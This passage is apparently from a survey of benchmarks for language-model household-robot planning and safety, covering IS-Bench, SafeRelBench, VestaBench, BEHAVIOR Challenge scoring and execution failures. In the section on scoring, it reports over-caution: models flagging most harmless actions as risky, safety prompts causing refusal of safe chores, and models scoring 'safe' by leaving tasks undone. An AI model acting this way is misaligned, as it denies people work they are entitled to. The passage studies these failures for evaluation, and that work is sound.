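The second rule has no deadline, so the robot could leave the burner on while it cleans the bathroom. Zhan and colleagues leave out timed rules because current household simulators don't model time accurately enough.

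### IS-Bench: hazards that appear during the task

IS-Bench has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, built from BEHAVIOR-1K tasks in the OmniGibson simulator. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety principles for household scenes, then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate, which left 30, such as turning off burners after use. They then looked for existing risks in each task and added new ones, for instance by placing a bottle of oil on the stove.

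Some risks appear only as the robot acts. For example, the robot can't see that a plate in a closed cabinet is stained until it opens the door. The model therefore chooses one action at a time from 18 skills and receives new images from five cameras after each action. Pre-cautions make up 24.2% of the risks and post-cautions 75.8%. For every task, people ran a reference plan in the simulator to confirm that the robot could complete it safely.

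Lu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 with three prompts. The first contains a general reminder to consider hazards, the second tells the model to identify the risks before planning, and the third states the exact safety conditions. Each cell below gives two percentages, the task success rate and then the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that the model completes without violating any triggered condition.

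| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4 / 32.3 | 52.2 / 28.0 | 72.0 / 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 45.3 |

(The first three models' scores are all multiples of 1.25%, so they probably come from 80 scenarios, not all 161.)

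With the general reminder, more than half of GPT-4o's successes were unsafe. Telling it to identify risks first cut its unsafe successes from 47.5% of tasks to 20%, but its safe success rate stayed the same because it failed more tasks. The same prompt raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's safe success rate by ten percentage points, with little loss in overall task success.

The models handled post-cautions much better than pre-cautions. With the general reminder, GPT-4o satisfied 81.5% of the post-cautions it triggered but only 16.7% of the pre-cautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out many post-cautions from the text of its past actions, such as turning on a stove, but has to look at the scene to notice something like a stained plate.

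GPT-4o satisfied 94.1% of pre-cautions when it was given the exact conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail by not noticing risks, since the stronger models can usually deal with a risk once they know about it. The result doesn't show why they miss risks, because a condition about removing stains from a plate, for example, gives the model both the fact that the plate is dirty and the fact that this matters. Poor vision seems to be part of the problem, because drawing boxes around visible objects raised the share of risks that models named before planning by an average of 13.5 percentage points.

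### SafeRelBench: hazards that depend on position

*SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hazards that come from how objects are placed relative to each other. For example, moving a box is harmless unless a vase is standing on it. Of the 507 samples, 248 involve a hazardous relation (72 support, 86 containment and 90 proximity). The other 259 are controls with the same task format, simulator and actions, but without the hazardous relation. As with IS-Bench's pre-cautions, the safety condition must hold before the risky action.

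The seven agents plan step by step and receive the formal goal along with the image. Averaged over the three relations, their task success ranged from 52% to 73% and their safe success from 16% to 40%. In the controls, task success was 83% to 94%, and the best safe success rate was 91%. These are the task and safe success rates of four of the agents, in percent:

| Samples | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
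|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 79 / 49 | 70 / 44 | 69 / 40 | 67 / 42 |
| Support, control | 94 / 93 | 99 / 94 | 97 / 93 | 100 / 96 |
| Containment | 87 / 34 | 87 / 35 | 75 / 20 | 76 / 27 |
| Containment, control | 86 / 3 | 83 / 30 | 87 / 56 | 86 / 80 |
| Proximity | 53 / 37 | 53 / 38 | 31 / 21 | 53 / 29 |
| Proximity, control | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 96 / 96 |

The controls work as intended for support. Almost every success is safe when the support relation is absent, and over a third are unsafe when it is present. For proximity, most of the drop in safe success comes from failing the task altogether, which accounts for 46 of the 62 points that GPT-5.4 lost.

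The containment controls are an exception. GPT-5.4 completed 86% of them but only 3% safely, far worse than with the hazardous relation. Yang, Li and colleagues explain that these controls contain other difficult hazards. In the proximity controls, all seven agents' successes were safe, so the remaining safety conditions there must be very easy to meet. The benchmark is good evidence that models overlook hazardous relations, but weak evidence that they find relations harder than other hazards.

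Yang, Li and colleagues also tried two stronger safety prompts on the support tasks. These helped some models but sometimes lowered their task success, as in IS-Bench.

### VestaBench: misleading homes and harmful requests

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) describes the scene in text and tests safety in the final state. It consists of 100 tasks written for VirtualHome and 50 BEHAVIOR tasks with added safety conditions. Some tasks have an "adversarial environment", meaning a safe way to finish exists but something about the home is misleading. In one, the robot has to make toast and the bread is already in the toaster. The scene description included this, but the model assumed the bread was on the kitchen table.

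Another 30 of the VirtualHome tasks are harmful instructions, such as washing a cooking pot in the washing machine. The correct response is an action called "Avoid", which the prompt tells the model to use for harmful requests. The models used it in only one or two of the 30 cases. Newer models also comply often. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that seven frontier models refused 73% of harmful robot requests made in text, but only 25% when they had to write the robot's control program.

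Sadhu and colleagues compared writing the whole plan at once with choosing one action at a time. A third method adds written reasoning and a second attempt after criticism from GPT-4.1. The table again gives task success and safe success in percent.

| Model | Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | one go | 10 / 8 | 32 / 32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | stepwise | 42 / 24 | 60 / 58 |
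| GPT-4.1-mini | stepwise, with critic | 54 / 38 | 78 / 74 |
| Qwen3-32B | one go | 9 / 6 | 22 / 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | stepwise | 41 / 25 | 34 / 32 |
| Qwen3-32B | stepwise, with critic | 55 / 31 | 60 / 56 |

Stepwise planning tripled GPT-4.1-mini's safe successes on VirtualHome, but also raised its unsafe successes from 2 to 18. When the model wrote the whole plan at once, only 13% of its plans were executable, so most failed before they could become unsafe successes. A stepwise planner can recover from an illegal action, which probably explains much of its advantage. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found no significant improvement from stepwise planning in preliminary tests with fully described scenes.

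The prompt partly explains the high safety scores on BEHAVIOR. It instructs the model to turn off whatever it turned on and close whatever it opened, and the sample task's safety conditions include a closed cabinet and a sink that is off. Without these guidelines, GPT-4.1-mini's stepwise safe success fell from 58% to 40%.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A checker can detect only the hazards it has conditions for. IS-Bench's simulator tests 21 of the 30 safety principles. The other nine, which include putting away sharp tools and drying a wet floor, were too hard to formalise, so they are assessed only when a model is asked to name risks before planning. A plan that leaves a knife on the floor can therefore still be scored as a safe success. The simulation also leaves out other people, so it doesn't test risks such as someone walking past the stove or reaching for the knife.

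A list can also be too strict. IS-Bench treats an open cabinet door as a tripping hazard, and a model that leaves one open is denied a safe success just as if it had left a stove lit. Farag and colleagues grade their 41 hazards by severity, so an evaluator can report serious violations separately. Two of the three strongest models they tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still triggered about 15% of the high-severity hazards on average.

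An evaluator can look for missing conditions by showing people who haven't seen the list a sample of the plans that passed. Anything they object to is a candidate for a new condition.

### Scoring as safe by doing little

A robot can satisfy safety conditions by not doing the task, which can distort its score. In VestaBench's toast task, the listed conditions are that the bread is on a plate and the toaster is off, so a robot that moves the bread to the plate without toasting it passes both.

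Counting only triggered conditions doesn't solve the problem. When given IS-Bench's exact safety conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B satisfied 100% of the pre-cautions it triggered but completed only 1.8% of the tasks.

Safe success rates prevent this, because a plan has to reach the goal to count. For a fuller picture, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. They can be calculated from the rates that Farag and colleagues report for 243 household tasks, each of which has at least one safe solution. The figures are percentages of tasks:

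| Model and prompt | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic | 35.8 | 57.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, basic | 11.9 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, safety examples and guidelines | 53.1 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, also told to review its plan | 48.1 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 17.3 |

Gemini and Qwen have the same overall safety rate, 37.4%, but most of Qwen's safe plans fail to complete the task. Having GPT-5-mini review its own plans raised its safety rate from 60.9% to 70.0% but lowered its safe success rate by five percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to complete a task unsafely than to leave it unfinished.

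Over-caution can make a robot useless. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a proposed action was risky in a given scene, and Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. *MADRA* (2025) reports that a safety prompt made a single agent refuse up to 40% of safe household instructions.

Safe success on ordinary chores reveals such refusals, but it doesn't measure whether a model correctly refuses harmful requests. Measuring that requires a second set of tasks, such as VestaBench's 30 harmful instructions, with its own score. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on that set and 0% on the chores, and averaging the two scores would hide both results.

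## What a valid plan leaves untested in execution

Even a checker that tests safety conditions compares a plan only with a description of the home. Whether a robot could carry out an accepted plan depends on an assumption that all these checks share.

### The assumption behind symbolic checks

A symbolic check assumes that the robot can carry out every action the schemas allow, and that each action then has exactly its listed effects. This assumption is known as the downward refinement property. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named it in 1991, in work on planners that first solve a problem in outline and then fill in the details. A problem has the property if every valid outline can be filled in without changing the outline. For a household robot, the plan is the outline, and the movements of the arms and wheels are the details.

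Real kitchens break this assumption in several ways:

| Situation | According to the schema | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| a cup stands behind a bottle | the cup is within reach and the hand is empty, so the robot can grasp it | the arm can't get past the bottle without knocking it over |
| a wet cup slips | the robot now holds the cup | the cup is on the floor, perhaps in pieces |
| the freezer door jams | the freezer is now open | the door is shut, and the food can't go in |

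Only the bottle case clearly violates the property in Bacchus and Yang's strict sense, because no movement can achieve the step unless the plan adds an action to move the bottle. The cup slips because the robot performed a bad grasp when a good one was available. The jammed door could be either kind of failure, depending on whether the robot can pull harder. The distinction matters for recovery because trying again may work for the cup but not for the bottle.

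Better schemas help only partly because of the qualification problem. A schema writer could require that nothing stand in front of the cup, but can't list every such condition. ViPlan's check after each action would detect the slip and the jam if the model reads the image correctly.

### How simulators carry out an action

ViPlan's household tasks and the BEHAVIOR part of Embodied Agent Interface skip the movement and set the scene directly to each action's end state. This makes it true almost by construction that an action whose preconditions hold will produce its postconditions. The shortcut suits a test of planning, but the resulting success rate is almost no evidence of whether a robot could do the chore.

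*From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicEnvPlan, which deliberately disrupts plans in the OmniGibson simulator. Each episode is meant to include two disturbances. One changes the surroundings, for example by closing a cabinet or moving an object that the model has already seen. The other interferes with an action, so that the robot drifts off course, fails outright or loses an object it had placed successfully. The model chooses one high-level action at a time and has a record of its last five steps.

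The test set has 21 combinations of a task and a home. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Tasks completed | Recovered after an invalid step | Repeated an invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 33 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 36 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 33 | 17 | 29 |
| … trained on ordinary runs | 48 | 47 | 28 |
| … and on runs with disturbances | 76 | 69 | 16 |

Training on successful recoveries let a small model match Claude Opus 4.6 on completed tasks. Their ranking is uncertain, because the fully trained model completed two fewer tasks in a separate set of runs, for a score of 67%. Removing the record of recent steps had a much larger effect. Without it, the trained model completed none of the 21 tasks, presumably because it couldn't tell what it had just tried.

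The disturbances are milder than real accidents because Yuan and colleagues require each one to be recoverable. For example, a cup may move but not shatter. The model issues commands such as GRASP and the simulator carries out the movement, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about motor control.

A simulator can also compute forces and contacts while the robot moves its joints, so cups slip and robots fall over without anyone programming these failures. But most such simulators still pause while the model computes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the standard limits on RoboDojo, a robot manipulation benchmark, allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. In the paper's prototype home, where time keeps running during computation, the model correctly decided to turn off the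 burner once an egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds too late and the egg was charred.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge states each goal as predicates in BDDL, as the text-only challenge does for its BEHAVIOR tasks, but the robot has to drive, reach and grip to achieve it. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. The challenge had 50 tasks in 2025 and 100 in 2026, each with 200 recorded human demonstrations. The time limit is now 1.5 times the average human time, down from 2 times.

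The organisers rank entries by Q-score. A run that meets the whole goal scores 1, and any other run scores the fraction of goal conditions that hold, using whichever acceptable version of the goal gives the highest score. The final score averages the runs within each task, then averages across tasks.

Suppose the goal is to put four cups in the sink, and the robot gets four, two, two and no cups there in four runs:

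Q = (4/4 + 2/4 + 2/4 + 0/4) / 4 = 0.5

The full success rate is 25%. Another robot could reach the same Q by always moving exactly two cups, with a success rate of zero. Something similar happened with the 2026 runner-up, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In one round of ten runs per task, its Q was 0.5 both for picking up toys and for bringing water. It never finished picking up the toys, but it brought the water in half of the runs.

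These are the top three in each year on hidden test instances. The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's provisional *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 figures come from He and colleagues.

| Year | Team | Q-score | Full success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4 |
| 2025 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4 |
| 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8 |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2 |
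| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2 |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6 |

On public instances of the 50 tasks from 2025, IF1001 scored 0.588, compared with 0.261 for the 2025 winner, so the improvement does not come from easier new tasks.

Most of these systems do not produce plans that a checker could score. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the 2025 winner, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. Its input includes a learned code for each of the 50 tasks instead of the instruction. The order of steps is implicit in what the network learned from demonstrations. Those demonstrations were all successful, so they included no examples of recovery, and small errors led the network into situations that were not in its training data.

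Many of the remaining failures come from inconsistent execution. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each task instance from all their past evaluations, the success rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids selecting results this way for a submission, but the higher rate shows that some sequence of movements reached the goal in about four-fifths of the instances, so the failures there were not due to an impossible task.

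A physics simulator also can't correct a badly chosen goal. The complete goal for cooking bacon, as printed in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, is that all the bacon is cooked and the refrigerator is open, and burned bacon still counts as cooked.

### A GPT-6 Astra agent on 14 tasks

The team that won in 2025 came ninth in 2026. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Q of 0.392 for the team's new learned policy on the public instances of all 100 tasks. The team also gave 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. On those tasks, the agent's mean Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy.

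The agent has three tools:

- **observe** returns the views from the three cameras in one image, along with the robot's state as text.
- **xyz** uses the depth camera to give the position of every pixel relative to the robot.
- **act** takes one physical goal, such as a position for the gripper. An ordinary control program moves the joints towards it 30 times per simulated second, stops if the motion stalls, and reports what the robot achieved.

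The agent can't sense contact or force, so it has to judge from the images and finger positions whether a grasp is holding. Early versions of the agent estimated positions from the images alone and missed objects by centimetres. In the team's experience, improving the tools mattered more than how the prompts were worded.

Before the evaluation, the agent practised each task on training instances:

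1. It studied the goal and the human demonstrations, and listed the difficult parts, such as a grasp or an insertion.
2. It saved the scene just before one of these parts, tried it, and read which goal conditions held.
3. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with a person's, restored the scene and tried again.
4. Once a part worked, it wrote down the commands and measurements. It then ran the whole task without restoring anything.

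The team then froze the conversation and notes and started every test run from a fresh copy. The agent could no longer save scenes or see which conditions held. Some evidence suggests that the practice carried over to new layouts. In the last two days of practice, 8 of 17 first attempts on unfamiliar training instances succeeded.

The score of 0.639 is not an estimate for all 100 tasks. The team practised 27 tasks and chose 14 on which the policy was weak and the agent had either done better in trials or had little score to lose. Choosing tasks where the policy is weak widens the gap between the policy and the agent, and choosing tasks where the agent succeeded raises the agent's score. But the agent might do better on tasks that are easy for the policy, so 0.639 could be too high or too low for the full set.

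Replacing the policy's results with the agent's on 14 of 100 tasks would raise the overall score by 0.14 × (0.639 − 0.108), or about 0.07, from 0.392 to 0.466. The team submitted 0.446 because only 106 of the agent's 140 runs were ready in time. These scores come from the team's own evaluations, since the organisers ran hidden tests only for the top entries.

A different GPT-6 Astra agent, from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, is a better guide to the full set. According to He and colleagues, it fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one run each, which is below the winner's 48.2%. Preparation and execution averaged over 400 minutes per task.

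Larchenko and colleagues found that their agent struggled mainly with precise and efficient movement, including pouring and placing. It also sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't. Checking a symbolic plan would not reveal the movement errors, at least.

### Real robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports trials on eight real robot platforms, in which a person judged success by the physical outcome. GPT-6 Astra successfully picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, but failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug. A symbolic plan for inserting a plug is hardly longer than one for putting a cup on a shelf, so a plan's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to carry out.

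Some of the trials come close to holding the plan fixed while changing the execution. With one pair of robot hands, the model completed none of three grasps when it had to work out the finger movements itself, but all three when it used grasping routines written by a person. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, a robot making coffee had to recover after mishandling the filter. At one step, retrying with the ordinary policy worked in 14 of 100 trials, compared with 94 of 100 when an added network adjusted the movement using the history of the failed attempt. A symbolic plan would represent both kinds of retry as the same repeated action.

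Other failures came from hardware. On one robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers, and contact with a table could trigger a protective stop. The final outcome alone doesn't show whether a trial failed because of such a fault or because the plan missed a step. Few household trials on real robots seem to score the plan and the physical result separately, although this would add only the modest work of saving each plan, checking it against the schemas, and recording which action failed.

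### Reporting the stages

Suppose a model writes plans for 100 chores. A checker accepts 80, and the robot carries out 48 of those. The calculation is:

0.80 (valid plans) × 0.60 (valid plans carried out) = 0.48

This multiplication is exact because the second rate counts only valid plans. If the robot also completes three chores with plans that the checker rejected, perhaps because a schema was too strict, the overall success rate is 51%. Those three are worth reporting separately because they point to faults in the schemas.

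Problems arise when the two rates come from different tests, for example when people supply the plans for the physical test. Multiplying them then assumes that the chores that are easy to plan are no easier or harder to carry out than the rest. Here is an invented case where that is false:

| Chores | Valid plans | Carried out, given a valid plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 90% | 81% |
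| 50 hard | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 70% | 55% | 45.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 38.5%, which is seven points too low, because the valid plans are mostly for chores that are also easy to carry out. If many of the chores were like inserting a plug, which is easy to plan but hard to carry out, the product would be too high.

The same problem affects the steps within one plan. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested learned skills in BEHAVIOR-1K, each from a clean starting point taken from a human demonstration. Moving to an object succeeded in 77% of trials, picking up in 97%, placing inside in 85%, opening a door in 100% and closing one in 67%. The seven-step apple plan needs three moves and one of each of the others. If the steps were independent, it would succeed about 25%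 of the time:

0.77³ × 1.00 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.67 ≈ 0.25

When Rui and colleagues chained the same skills on ten tasks, almost no run achieved its goal, and the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps. The comparison is rough because many of these tasks are longer than the apple chore, and some skills had only six or seven isolated trials. But in the traces, one skill can leave the robot badly placed for the next. The robot can move to a can and stop where it sees the can but can't grip it, or open a door and lose sight of what it needs next. The schema would record reachable(can) whether or not the robot had stopped where it could grip the can.

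Fixing one stage also changes which failures appear at the next. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed the same ten tasks in 2025 and 2026. They attributed 13.0 failed runs to a wrong order of actions in the first year and 6.7 in the second, dividing a run among its causes when it had several. Dexterity failures stayed at about 30, although the robot seemed better at recovering from them. The researchers suggest that more runs now reach the difficult movements. To measure execution without this effect, an evaluator can give every version of the robot the same valid plans and start each step from the same saved states, then run the full chores as a separate test.
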